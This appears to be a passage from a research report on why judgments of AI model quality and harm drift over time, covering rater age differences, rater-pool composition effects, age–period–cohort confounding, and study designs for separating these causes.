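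The dates help explain why people disagreed about whether Claude had declined. Willison (2025) quoted a company notice describing two bugs. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5, with a growing impact from August 29 to September 4. The second affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5. On September 12, Anthropic added an older model, Opus 3, to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), commentators pointed to the difficulty of running the service on three different hardware platforms.

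A fault that affects few requests can still reach many people. If 1% of answers are faulty at random and 100,000 users each send 20 requests, about 18,000 users will see at least one bad answer. The other 82,000 can truthfully say that Claude works as well as ever for them. But users can't tell from a single bad answer whether there is a fault or they were just unlucky, so some of those 18,000 would be right about the service without good evidence.

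### Telling a changed model from a changed memory

The most direct way to check a complaint that a model has become worse is to compare its new answers with saved ones instead of relying on memory. While users are satisfied, a researcher runs a set of ordinary prompts through the product and saves the answers, along with people's ratings of their quality. When complaints begin, the researcher runs the same prompts again. Raters then compare each saved answer with its new counterpart, in random order and without dates. In a separate session, raters similar to the original ones score the saved answers again without seeing the new answers, which could influence their scores.

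| Blind choice between saved and new answers | Ratings of the saved answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the saved answers | Same as before | The system got worse |
| No preference | Lower than before | The raters' standard rose or they now notice more faults |
| No preference | Same as before | Users misremember the old answers or now ask for more |
| Raters prefer the saved answers | Lower than before | Both the system and the raters changed |

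Researchers can test memory directly by asking complaining users whether the old answers were better before having them compare old and new ones. If users are sure the old answers were better but choose the new ones half the time, their complaint probably comes from an inaccurate memory. Unlike participants in surveys about morality, chatbot users can look again at what they remember and compare it directly with the present.

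Comparing new answers with saved ones is fair only if the saved ones are a representative sample. If users saved answers because they were impressive, those answers will seem better than new ones even if the model has not changed, for the same reason that a user who remembers the best of ten answers is usually disappointed by the eleventh. Saving several answers to each prompt also helps show how much the quality normally varies.

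Rare faults are hard to detect by comparing saved answers with new ones. With 200 pairs, the share of votes for the saved answers has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and a bug that affects 1% of requests would spoil only about two of the new answers. A company looking for such a bug would do better to rerun the requests that users complained about, many times and on each type of server.

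Researchers also have to test the product that people use. When complaints about Claude returned in the spring of 2026, the causes Anthropic found were in the software around the model, and programmers who used the API directly were unaffected. A researcher who only sent saved prompts through the API would have missed the problem.

People's memories of old models matter less for Arena's votes. Voters judged the answers in front of them, and Chen and colleagues used votes recorded at the time. Rosy memories of how the same models used to answer are therefore unlikely to explain why voters increasingly rejected unchanged models, especially since the models' names were hidden. Memories of better answers from other chatbots could still have raised voters' standards.

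### Where the comparison with fisheries fails

Because fish stocks declined, young fishers expect too few fish. AI models have mostly improved, so someone who first used a chatbot in 2026 may expect more of one than a person who started in 2022. Generational amnesia would then lead newcomers to underestimate how much models have improved, and to rate an old model's answers lower than its first users did. People who joined Arena later cast harsher first votes, which fits this prediction, though they may have differed from earlier voters in other ways too.

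Ecology offers little evidence about baselines that rise. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* defines shifting baseline syndrome broadly enough to include people who misjudge how much nature has improved. But younger people had the higher baseline in only nine of the 77 measures that Soga and Gaston reviewed, and most of those differences were not statistically significant. Soga and Gaston cannot tell whether upward shifts are rare or researchers have seldom looked for or published them.

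The past is also easier to recover in AI. No one can show a young fisher the Gulf of California as it was in 1950, but a newcomer can try an old model if its weights are public or its developer still runs it. Fishing communities change over decades, while one person can use several generations of chatbots in three years, so personal amnesia may matter more for AI than for fisheries.

Caution about what AI should be allowed to do could follow the fisheries pattern more closely. Someone whose first chatbot could only write text may be uneasy when an AI system sends emails or changes files without asking, while someone whose first system did both may see nothing unusual in it. If each group of newcomers accepts the permissions it finds and a little more, people's idea of a safe limit could loosen without anyone deciding that it should. An organization can come to accept a danger in a similar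 way, but with AI no one has to review the evidence, because the newcomers never knew the stricter limit. This is a hypothesis, and its support comes from other technologies.

The closest evidence is a December 2019 survey about what people think corrupts the young. In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) report asking 1,500 American adults about 24 technologies and social changes. About 73% thought social media was corrupting young people, compared with 5% for radio, which had caused similar alarm when it was new. People were 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they had not grown up with it. A generally gloomy outlook among older people cannot explain this result, because Protzko and Schooler compared each person's answers about different items.

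Part of the gap came from differences between the items. More people considered newer ones, such as social media, corrupting, and fewer people had grown up with them. When Protzko and Schooler allowed for these differences, the gap shrank from about nine percentage points to four. The survey also stated that children appeared to be in decline before asking participants for the causes, which may have encouraged them to find some. Someone who thinks a technology is harmless to children may also still not want to give it access to a bank account.

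Growing familiarity with AI does not necessarily make people less careful about it. Newcomers may hear about serious accidents before they try it, and experienced users may have learned where it fails. Looser limits could also be justified if the systems have become more reliable. A proper test would meet the conditions that Papworth and colleagues set. Researchers would need a record of what AI systems were allowed to do each year and how often they caused harm. They would also ask people who started using AI in different years which actions should require a human's approval. If the baseline had shifted, people who started later would allow more actions without approval than people who started earlier, and would not know that the limits had once been tighter.

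## How verdicts differ between younger and older raters

Younger and older raters may judge the same AI system differently if their idea of normal AI depends on when they grew up or first used it. A change in the mix of ages among raters could then be mistaken for a change in the system. Researchers have compared which AI outputs different age groups prefer and what they consider harmful, and the differences they found range from clear to almost none.

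### Preferences among the general public

The clearest gap in preferences appears in HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. As Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. Each person chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once, sending every message to both. They said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or declared a tie. Prolific recruited them in 22 groups defined by country plus age, ethnicity or politics.

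Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by counting how many places each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

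Older raters also declared more ties. On the overall question, ties rose from 9.7% at ages 18–34 to 12.5% at 55 and over. On reasoning and task performance they rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older raters find it harder to tell which model is more useful. But older raters may notice the same differences and consider them too small to matter, and the tie rates are consistent with either explanation. The groups also saw different pairs, because each had its own tournament, in which an algorithm picked the matchups with the least certain outcomes.

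All three authors work for Prolific, which stands to gain if AI companies decide they need raters of many ages and backgrounds. They published the data, so other researchers can check the result.

### How HUMAINE separates age from other differences

A 25-year-old Black Labour voter belongs to three of HUMAINE's groups at once. If this person prefers model A to model B, the vote alone doesn't show whether the preference is due to age, ethnicity, politics or none of these. Petrova and colleagues handle this by extending the Bradley–Terry method.

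They start by giving every model a skill $\theta$ that all raters share. Each age, ethnic and political group then gets its own adjustment to that skill, positive if the group likes the model more than others do. For a particular rater, A's advantage over B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_A - u_B)$$

where $u_A$ is the sum of the rater's three group adjustments for model A, and $u_B$ is the same sum for B. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The advantage determines the chance of each verdict:

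$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p_B = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

$\nu$ sets how common ties are. Suppose it is 0.2 and A's shared skill is 0.1 higher than B's. If a young rater's adjustments add 0.15 to A's advantage, $\eta$ is 0.25, and the rater picks A 57% of the time and B 34%. If an older rater's adjustments subtract 0.15, $\eta$ is −0.05, and the rater picks A 43% of the time and B 48%.

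The next step, *partial pooling*, guards against reading too much into small samples. It estimates from the data how large age adjustments typically are, and does the same for ethnicity and politics. If age groups mostly agree, it treats an odd result in one group as probable noise and shrinks that group's adjustment toward zero. The adjustment shrinks less when the group has many consistent votes.

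Finally, the leaderboard weights the adjustments by each group's share of the census population. If a model's age adjustments are +0.15 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and −0.15 for the old, and these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, the weighted average is −0.015. Divided by $\sqrt{3}$, as before, this lowers the model's skill by about 0.009.

This method assumes that age makes the same difference whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the US, it held well for age and politics, as their combinations explained only 7% of the variation beyond their separate effects. For age and ethnicity the figure was 41%, although no combination's tie rate was more than two percentage points from the prediction. In the UK, one combination of ethnicity and politics was 8.5 points off, but some of those groups were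 tiny, with as few as 26 observations.

### Preferences among advertising professionals

Age mattered much less when professionals judged work in their own field. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people, nearly all from advertising and marketing, to choose between campaign ideas that 16 models had written for well-known brands. Across 11,012 comparisons, the four age groups between 25 and 64 rated the models broadly alike.

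The youngest and oldest participants seemed to differ more, but they cast too few votes to show it. People aged 18–24 cast 192 votes and those aged 65–74 cast 97. Each vote compared two models, so each model appeared about 24 times in the younger group and 12 times in the older. The standard error of a win rate is about 10 percentage points with 24 comparisons and about 14 with 12. In the whole study, the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time, so errors of that size can easily change how the models rank.

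The differences between models were also small, so age groups had little to disagree about. People who have spent years in the same industry may have learned the same idea of a good campaign, whatever their age.

### Judgments of harm

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found almost no overall age difference in how harmful people consider AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image a model generated from it. The prompts came from a contest to find harmless-looking requests that produce harmful images, and the researchers favored pairs that had divided trained safety raters. They recruited people in 30 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age, and kept ratings from 637 people. Each person scored about 50 pairs from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

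The probability that a rater aged 18–27 gave a higher score than one aged 44 or over was 0.503, where 0.5 means no difference. The same probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters, the largest ethnic difference, and 0.55 for women and men. The youngest group's mean score was 0.97 and the oldest group's was 0.96, while Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77.

The age difference was statistically significant, but with about 32,000 ratings even a trivial difference can be. The year before, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same averages. It listed among its key findings that the youngest raters were more likely to flag images as unsafe, which is a misleading summary of a probability of 0.503.

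Age mattered more in combination with ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's own members by their agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with one another than with other raters. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole, but 1.38 for Black raters in that age group. It was 1.29 for Black raters aged 28–43 and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. Among the age-and-ethnicity combinations, only the 1.38 and 1.29 ratios remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested. Younger Black raters therefore agreed with one another about which images were worse, but did not necessarily give higher scores.

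In simulations with five raters per image, the youngest raters caught more cases of bias than the older groups. The age groups hardly differed on sexual or violent images.

An older dataset, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), showed a larger gap. It contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot, which predates ChatGPT, into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 104 Americans each rated all 350 conversations.

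Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed all of DICES (252 raters and 1,340 conversations) and found that younger raters called more conversations unsafe. They estimated an odds ratio of 0.65 for the trend with age (95% interval 0.55 to 0.77), which means that older groups were less likely to choose "unsafe". One passage in the paper's results gives the opposite direction, but the tables, plot and discussion all show younger raters choosing "unsafe" more often.

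As in DIVE, the effect of age depended on ethnicity. For conversations that experts had graded by severity, the odds ratio was 0.55 among White raters but about 0.91 among East Asian raters, which is close to no trend.

Not every conversation followed the overall pattern. In one, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. In the oldest group, 67% of raters called this unsafe, compared with 55% in the youngest. Those groups had only 27 and 49 raters, so the reversal could be chance. The gap between Black raters (70%) and White raters (36%) is harder to attribute to chance.

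### Why the findings differ

Findings about age conflict between HUMAINE and the Creativity Benchmark, which both measured preferences, and between DIVE and DICES, which both measured harm. Differences in study design probably explain these conflicts better than the idea that age affects what people like but not what they consider harmful.

HUMAINE reports changes in rank, which can make small differences look large. Suppose neighboring models on a leaderboard are 0.02 apart in skill. If an age group's adjustments raise one model by 0.06, it moves up three places, but it would win against a model it previously matched in only 53% of the votes that pick a winner. Such close spacing is realistic, since Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. DIVE reports averages, which don't exaggerate differences in this way.

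Chance also moves ranks. Each of HUMAINE's 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 160 for each model, so a model's win rate in one group has a standard error of about four percentage points. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would move by chance alone, which they could estimate by randomly shuffling participants' ages and recalculating the ranks. Still, chance doesn't easily explain why ranks moved about twice as far with age as with ethnicity or politics, since the groups were similar in size. Partial pooling may have widened this gap, because it shrinks differences most where groups appear to agree.

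HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, whereas DIVE's raters all judged pairs from the same set of 1,000. If older people ask more about health and younger people ask more about programming, a model that is good at health questions will rank higher among older people even if everyone judges answers the same way. The age gap in HUMAINE therefore mixes differences in judgment with differences in what people ask, so it doesn't measure how age affects verdicts. That mixture may still be what a company wants to know when choosing a chatbot for older customers.

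The age bands also differ. HUMAINE's oldest group starts at 55 and DIVE's at 44. If people over 55 scored images 0.2 points lower than everyone else and made up a quarter of DIVE's oldest group, that group's average would fall by only 0.05 points. A 30-year-old belongs to the youngest group in HUMAINE but the middle one in DIVE.

DICES probably magnified age differences by how it combined answers. Raters answered at least 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". If younger raters said yes to each question 3% of the time and older raters 2%, and the answers were independent, younger raters would call 39% of conversations unsafe and older raters 28%. The true magnification is smaller because real answers overlap, since a hateful reply can get a "yes" on several questions.

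None of these studies followed the same people over time, so they can't show whether an age gap comes from getting older or from belonging to a particular birth cohort.

### Does a rater's age predict their verdicts?

Even where age groups differ on average, a person's age may be a poor predictor of how they will rate a particular output. Assuming that individuals behave like their group's average is known as the *ecological fallacy*. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing raters' demographics helps to predict their verdicts.

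The researchers used 111,780 judgments from 5,002 Americans about whether social media comments were toxic. A language model processed each comment, and a separate final layer for each person predicted that person's verdict. In a second version, the researchers added a layer for each age group, shared by all its members. In a third, they assigned people to the groups at random, which kept the extra layers but removed any real information about age.

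Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding age layers did not significantly improve accuracy for any age group, and neither did adding layers for gender, education or sexual orientation. For raters aged 18–24, the accuracy score was 59.4 out of 100 without the age layers, 60.4 with real ages and 60.5 with shuffled ages.

The researchers caution that their system already had an average of about 22 ratings from each person, which may reveal whatever the person's age would have added. Age could be more useful for a new rater with no earlier ratings. They also tested only one characteristic at a time, and they suggest that single characteristics may be too coarse. DIVE gives this some support, since its most distinctive groups combined age with ethnicity. The researchers also expect group membership to matter more for comments about the groups themselves than for toxicity in general.

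Agreement between raters also suggests that age is a weak guide to an individual's verdicts. In DIVE, agreement among all raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Within the three age groups it was 0.25, 0.26 and 0.23, so raters in the same age group agreed with each other about as much as raters overall did.

Homan and colleagues found that the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variance in DICES ratings. Adding the rater's race, gender, age and education, and the phase of data collection, raised this only to 60.4%. Without the identities, these five variables explained 28%, so they do help predict the ratings of an unfamiliar rater. Age's own share must be smaller than 28%, however, because that figure includes phase, and the third phase used different conversations from the first two.

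One test of whether demographics help predict ratings changed two things at once. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to score DIVE's images, and its correlation with human ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt described a rater's gender, age and ethnicity. But that prompt also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, which the plain prompt did not, and this explanation alone could have produced the improvement.

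The strongest reply to the ecological fallacy is that predicting one person's verdict is a different task from predicting a pool's average. Suppose older raters flag 20% of a model's outputs and younger raters flag 30%, with equal numbers of each. Age then explains only 1.3% of the variance in individual verdicts. The best guess about any single verdict is "not flagged" whatever the rater's age, so knowing the age barely helps a system predict individual verdicts. Yet a pool of younger raters would report 50% more violations than a pool of older ones.

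### When the mix of raters changes

A safety team can therefore see its violation rate change because different people are doing the rating. Say that 70% of its raters are older and flag 20% of outputs, while the other 30% are younger and flag 30%. The overall rate is

$$0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 23\%$$

A year later, older raters make up 40% of the pool and younger raters 60%. The model is the same, and each group flags exactly what it did before, but the overall rate is now

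$$0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 26\%$$

If one of two groups of raters reports 10 more violations per hundred outputs than the other, and its share of the ratings grows by 30 percentage points, the team would report three more violations per hundred outputs without anyone having changed their mind. This composition effect equals the change in the group's share multiplied by the gap between the two groups.

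How much a company needs to worry about a change in its rater mix therefore depends on the gap between the groups' average scores. With DIVE's averages, the same change in mix would move the mean harm score by 0.003 points on the five-point scale if it were between the oldest and youngest raters, and by 0.13 if it were between White and Black raters. Balancing the pool by age but not ethnicity would leave the larger of these two effects uncontrolled.

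To remove the effect, the team can choose a fixed population and give each group the same share of the score every year:

$$\text{weighted rate} = W_{\text{older}}\,y_{\text{older}} + W_{\text{younger}}\,y_{\text{younger}}$$

Here $y$ is the rate at which a group flags outputs, and $W$ is the group's share of the fixed population. Each rater gets a weight equal to $W$ divided by the group's share of the actual rater pool. If the fixed population is half older and half younger, an older rater gets a weight of 0.71 in the first year, when older people are overrepresented in the pool, and 1.25 in the second, when they are underrepresented.

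| | Older raters flag | Younger raters flag | Older/younger mix | Raw rate | Weighted to 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 30% | 70/30 | 23% | 25% |
| Second year, nobody changes | 20% | 30% | 40/60 | 26% | 25% |
| Second year, everyone is stricter | 22% | 32% | 40/60 | 28% | 27% |

The raw rate in the last row is five points higher than in the first year. After weighting, two of those points come from raters flagging more often and three from the change in the mix of raters.

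When younger and older raters change by different amounts, the change in the weighted rate depends on the population used for weighting. If younger raters go from flagging 30% to 40% while older raters stay at 20%, the weighted rate rises by five points for a population split evenly between the groups, but by only three if 70% are older. Unequal drift is plausible, since older adults shifted their standards less than younger ones in the experiments with colored dots. Reporting each group's rate beside the total makes any such difference visible.

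### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting by age assumes that the older people in the pool judge like older people in general. Those who sign up for online studies may not, because they are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. DIVE's recruits also had at least some college education and had agreed to see harmful content, which people easily upset by it would tend to avoid. Giving older volunteers more weight can match the pool's age mix to the population's, but it doesn't correct for these other differences.

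Weighting by age also doesn't correct for characteristics that the team didn't record. Suppose that in every age group, people new to AI have a flag rate 10 percentage points higher than experienced users, and that the share of newcomers falls from 50% to 10%. The flag rate then drops by four points at every age, so weighting by age can't remove the drop. The team would mistake the change in experience for a change in the raters' standards or in the model. Few datasets record raters' past experience with AI, although it may matter more than age.

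Weighting also makes the average less precise when a group is underrepresented in the pool. If people over 65 are 20% of the population but only 50 of a pool's 1,000 raters, each of them must count four times. The weighted average is then only about as precise as one from 680 equally weighted raters, according to a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). If the pool has no raters over 65, weighting can't correct for their absence.

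Nor does weighting correct for harder questions when raters write their own prompts.

Finally, evaluators have to decide whose verdicts the score should represent. Weighting raters to match the census suits a service for the whole public but would mislead a company whose customers are mostly under 30. For judgments of harm, an average can also let a large group outvote the people whom the output concerns. If a pool had five White raters for every Black rater, and each group judged the reply about the lynching tree as it did in DICES, only 42% of the pool would call the reply unsafe, and a majority vote would rate it safe.

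## Separating age, generation, calendar time and experience

Suppose in 2026, raters aged 25 flag 30% of a model's outputs as harmful, while raters aged 45 flag 20%. If people grow more tolerant with age, the 25-year-olds will flag about 20% when they reach 45. If people born around 2001 are stricter for life, they will still flag 30%. The 2026 ratings fit both explanations, because the younger raters in a single survey are also the ones born later. Following the same people until 2046 would show whether their ratings changed, but not why, because AI and everyone's ideas about it would have changed too.

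### The age–period–cohort problem

Social scientists call this the *age–period–cohort problem*, where "period" means the date. A rater's age $A$, birth year $C$ and date of rating $P$ always satisfy $P = A + C$. Suppose each of them changes a score along a straight line:

$$\text{score} = \mu + \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $\alpha$ is the effect of being a year older, $\pi$ is the effect of each calendar year, and $\gamma$ is the effect of being born a year later. Now choose any number $k$, add it to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and subtract it from $\pi$. The predicted score changes by

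$$kA - kP + kC = k(A + C - P) = 0$$

Every value of $k$ therefore fits the data equally well. Data alone can't determine $k$, even with a larger sample, because age and calendar year together determine birth year. For example, everyone who turns 25 in 2026 was born in 2001.

The sociologists Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, explain that each kind of study measures only a mixture of effects. A survey on a single date measures $\alpha - \gamma$, which is −0.5 points a year in the example above. A study that follows people born in the same year measures $\alpha + \pi$. Surveys of a new group of 25-year-olds every year measure $\gamma + \pi$.

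The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect, so researchers can still detect bends and jumps in the data. If raters of every age became stricter in 2027 and milder again in 2028, the bump would be an effect of the date, because nobody's age or birth year jumped. If strictness fell until about age 40 and then leveled off in every survey year, the bend would be an effect of age.

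### The same problem with AI experience

Experience with AI obeys the same rule, because the date equals the date of first use plus the time since then. Suppose a company asks people to judge the same saved answers every year, and they reject the following shares:

| First used AI in | Rated in 2024 | Rated in 2025 | Rated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 2025 | – | 22% | 24% |
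| 2026 | – | – | 24% |

Veterans reject two points more each year, and each new group of first-time users rejects two points more than the previous year's group. The simplest explanation is a period effect of two points a year, meaning that everyone becomes stricter each year regardless of experience. But the figures fit just as well if the date has no effect, each year of use adds two points, and each new group starts two points stricter than the last. In 2026, people who started in 2024 and people who have just started would then both reject four points more than first-time users did in 2024, the first group because of two years of use and the second because they started two years later. The figures also fit if all three effects are one point a year, or if the period effect is three points and the other two are −1.

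Decisions based on this change depend on whether it came from the passage of time or from using AI. If it came with time, perhaps because of news coverage, people who stopped using AI in 2024 would still have reached 24% by 2026, whereas they would have stayed near 20% if it came from using AI.

A study that records both age and experience is subject to two rules, so it has two numbers like $k$ that the data can't determine. Over a year, a person grows a year older, gains a year of experience and lives through a year of events.

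### What assumptions can add

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by making explicit assumptions. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, start from the sums of effects that the data determine. In the table above, the experience and period effects sum to 2, as do the first-use cohort and period effects. If none of the three makes raters milder, each effect must lie between 0 and 2.

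Bends can tighten these limits. Suppose that between the second and third years of use, strictness falls by half a point relative to the straight line for experience. If we assume that experience never makes people milder, the slope for experience must be at least 0.5 to cancel the fall. The period effect can then be no more than 1.5, and the cohort effect must be at least 0.5. In a study of American homicide rates, Fosse and Winship combined several assumptions of this kind, including that the risk rises with age in adolescence and falls after young adulthood, and narrowed the limits almost to single numbers.

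Fosse and Winship are skeptical of other methods that produce single numbers without stating such assumptions openly. The most common method leaves out one of the three variables. In the example, leaving out the first-use cohort gives a period effect of 2 and no effect of experience. Another method assumes that two neighboring groups are equal. If people who started in 2025 were really one point stricter than those who started in 2024, assuming that they were equal would double the estimated period effect from 1 to 2.

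A family of methods that includes the popular *intrinsic estimator* picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared effects. In its simplest form, it would give 0.67 for experience, 1.33 for the period and 0.67 for the cohort, although the ratings give no reason to prefer those numbers. A *multilevel model*, which instead treats dates and cohorts as random variations around an average, tends to push the cohort trend toward zero. Fosse and Winship found this pattern in published work on subjects including vocabulary, trust and obesity. Two teams using respectable software on the same ratings could therefore disagree about the cause because they chose different methods.

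### The Arena trends

The trends in Arena's voting log are mixtures of this kind. The monthly rise of 1.90 points in regular voters' rejections combines experience with the date, and the rise of 1.25 points in newcomers' first votes combines arrival cohort with the date. If the two trends described the same kind of voter, each of the following would fit them equally well, in points a month:

| Effect of the date | Effect of experience | Effect of arriving later |
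|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1.90 | 0 | −0.65 |

If neither calendar time nor arriving later made voters milder, experience added between 0.65 and 1.90 points a month and calendar time added between 0 and 1.25. Under that assumption, experience is the only effect that can't be zero.

The lower limit of 0.65 is fragile, however, because the two trends describe different people. The regular voters' trend covers a small minority, whereas the newcomers' trend uses almost everyone's first vote. If the date simply affected regular voters more than casual ones, the gap between 1.90 and 1.25 would not reflect experience at all.

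"Experience" here also means time since a person's first recorded vote, so some of the apparent effect of arriving later could come from experience with chatbots elsewhere. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting each person's earlier votes. Two people who arrived on the same day can have cast different numbers of votes, so the count isn't tied to the calendar as elapsed time is. But people who vote often may be more critical to begin with, which would affect the comparison of frequent and occasional voters in the same month.

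### Generational labels

A survey on one date can't establish that a difference between younger and older raters is a "Gen Z" effect, meaning one due to birth cohort. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 48% of Americans aged 18–29 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group also used chatbots far more, and the survey can't separate the effects of youth, birth cohort and experience. Part of the gap also reflects uncertainty, since 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger. Among people who gave an opinion, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group expected a negative effect.

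Researchers who study workers have had the same difficulty for years. A National Academies expert committee reviewed their work for the US Army's behavioral research institute in *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020). The committee found that most studies surveyed easily available people at one point in time, and concluded that many supposed generational differences may reflect changes in work or the effects of aging and experience. Rudolph, Rauvola and colleagues argue in *Answers to 10 Questions About Generations and Generational Differences in the Workplace* (2020) that the small differences found between generations cannot be separated from age or period effects.

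The committee preferred a few studies that applied multilevel models to surveys from many years. These studies found little sign of generational differences in what people want from work and strong effects of the survey date. But if they used the kind of model that pushes cohort trends toward zero, they would have tended to find little generational difference even if generations did differ. The research therefore neither establishes nor rules out generational effects.

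The committee also noted a lack of evidence that any new technology changes one cohort more than it changes society as a whole. Although the committee wrote before ChatGPT existed, this is a reason not to assume that people who grow up with chatbots will judge them differently from other people.

Pew Research Center has also become more careful about generational labels. Fortune (2023) reported that Pew would largely stop framing its surveys around generations, and quoted Pew's social trends director, Kim Parker, as saying, "We'll only talk about generations when it adds value." Pew said it would no longer always use the labels by default, but it did not ban them.

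In studies of how people rate AI, "raters aged 18–34 in 2026" is more accurate than "Gen Z", because that band includes people born in the early 1990s, whom most definitions call millennials. Even if people born in 1981 and 2001 rated differently for decades, that wouldn't prove a generational difference, because the two groups always stay 20 years apart in age. If strictness falls steadily with age, the younger group will always be stricter.

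### Designs that supply missing information

To separate the causes, researchers have to collect information that ordinary ratings lack. The table lists five ways to do so.

| Design | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same people re-rate saved outputs | New raters, new prompts, changes in the model | Aging, AI experience, the date, practice with the test |
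| New raters judge the same old outputs each year | Practice with the test, new prompts, changes in the model | The date, differences between successive groups of recruits |
| Overlapping panels, with new people joining each year | Test practice, if newcomers match veterans in AI experience and drop-out is low | Any split of a steady trend between experience, cohort and date |
| A record of each person's AI use | The assumption that equal time since first use means equal exposure | Unrecorded exposure, other differences between heavy and light users |
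| Random assignment to a stronger or weaker model before rating | Age, birth cohort, date and past experience, apart from chance differences | Whether short exposure works like years of use |

A panel that re-rates saved outputs needs several rounds, because people contradict themselves even over short periods. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers, marking some as annoying. On hidden repeats, the first annotator gave the same label to 61 of 80 items and the second to 67 of 80. The second annotator marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A panel with only two rounds could easily mistake such a jump for a lasting change in standards.

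People also repeat some judgments more consistently than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places but changed many of the labels. These labels changed without any new technology to compare the myths against, so a panel should expect some of its verdicts on interpretive questions to change even without progress in AI.

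Practice may also change how people rate. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave to the same texts before and after a large annotation job, and how long they spent on each text. An AI company could similarly have raters judge the same saved outputs before and after a large annotation job, while a second group judges them on the same two dates without doing the job. If only the group that did the job became stricter, practice would be the likely cause.

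New recruits have had no practice, but the kind of people who sign up can change from one round to the next. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) recruited annotators from Prolific in several rounds, and later recruits passed fewer quality checks and needed more time. The researchers could not explain why, and for later studies they recruited everyone at once. A company that recruits new raters every year can't do that, but it can use the same advertisement, pay and entry test each time and recruit people of the same ages.

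Overlapping panels combine both approaches. Because veterans and newcomers give ratings on the same date, researchers can also see whether a sudden change affected everyone. The results still form a table like the one for 2024 to 2026, in which a steady trend has more than one possible explanation.

### Measuring exposure or assigning it

Age, birth cohort and date stand in for the causes that change people's minds, such as the models they have used or the news they have read, and researchers can try to measure those causes directly. Fosse and Winship cite a study of women's employment that replaced the date with the unemployment rate. This works only if the date affects the outcome solely through unemployment. Researchers can partly test this, because any remaining departures from a straight-line trend in the effect of the date would suggest another cause. More complex models include several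 causes at once. Researchers can estimate the total effects of age, cohort and date if they measure every route by which at least one of them affects the outcome.

For people who rate AI, the obvious cause to measure is the quality of the models each person has used. But if that measure rises in a straight line with the date, as average model quality nearly did on Arena, it can't separate the effects of age, generation and calendar time. Individual records would help because people's histories differ. One rater may have used the newest paid model every day since 2024, while another who started on the same day has used an old free one twice a month.

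Measuring how much people use AI does not explain why they use it that much. A demanding person may seek out the best model and also reject more answers, which would make it look as if the model had raised that person's standards. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the stronger model.

Morabito and colleagues' experiment on overselling and underselling models is a useful template. They randomly assigned nine people to each combination of actual and advertised model, so they could separate the effect of using a better model from the effect of believing it was better. To study standards, a team could add the final stage that Chen and colleagues propose, in which everyone judges the same saved answers.

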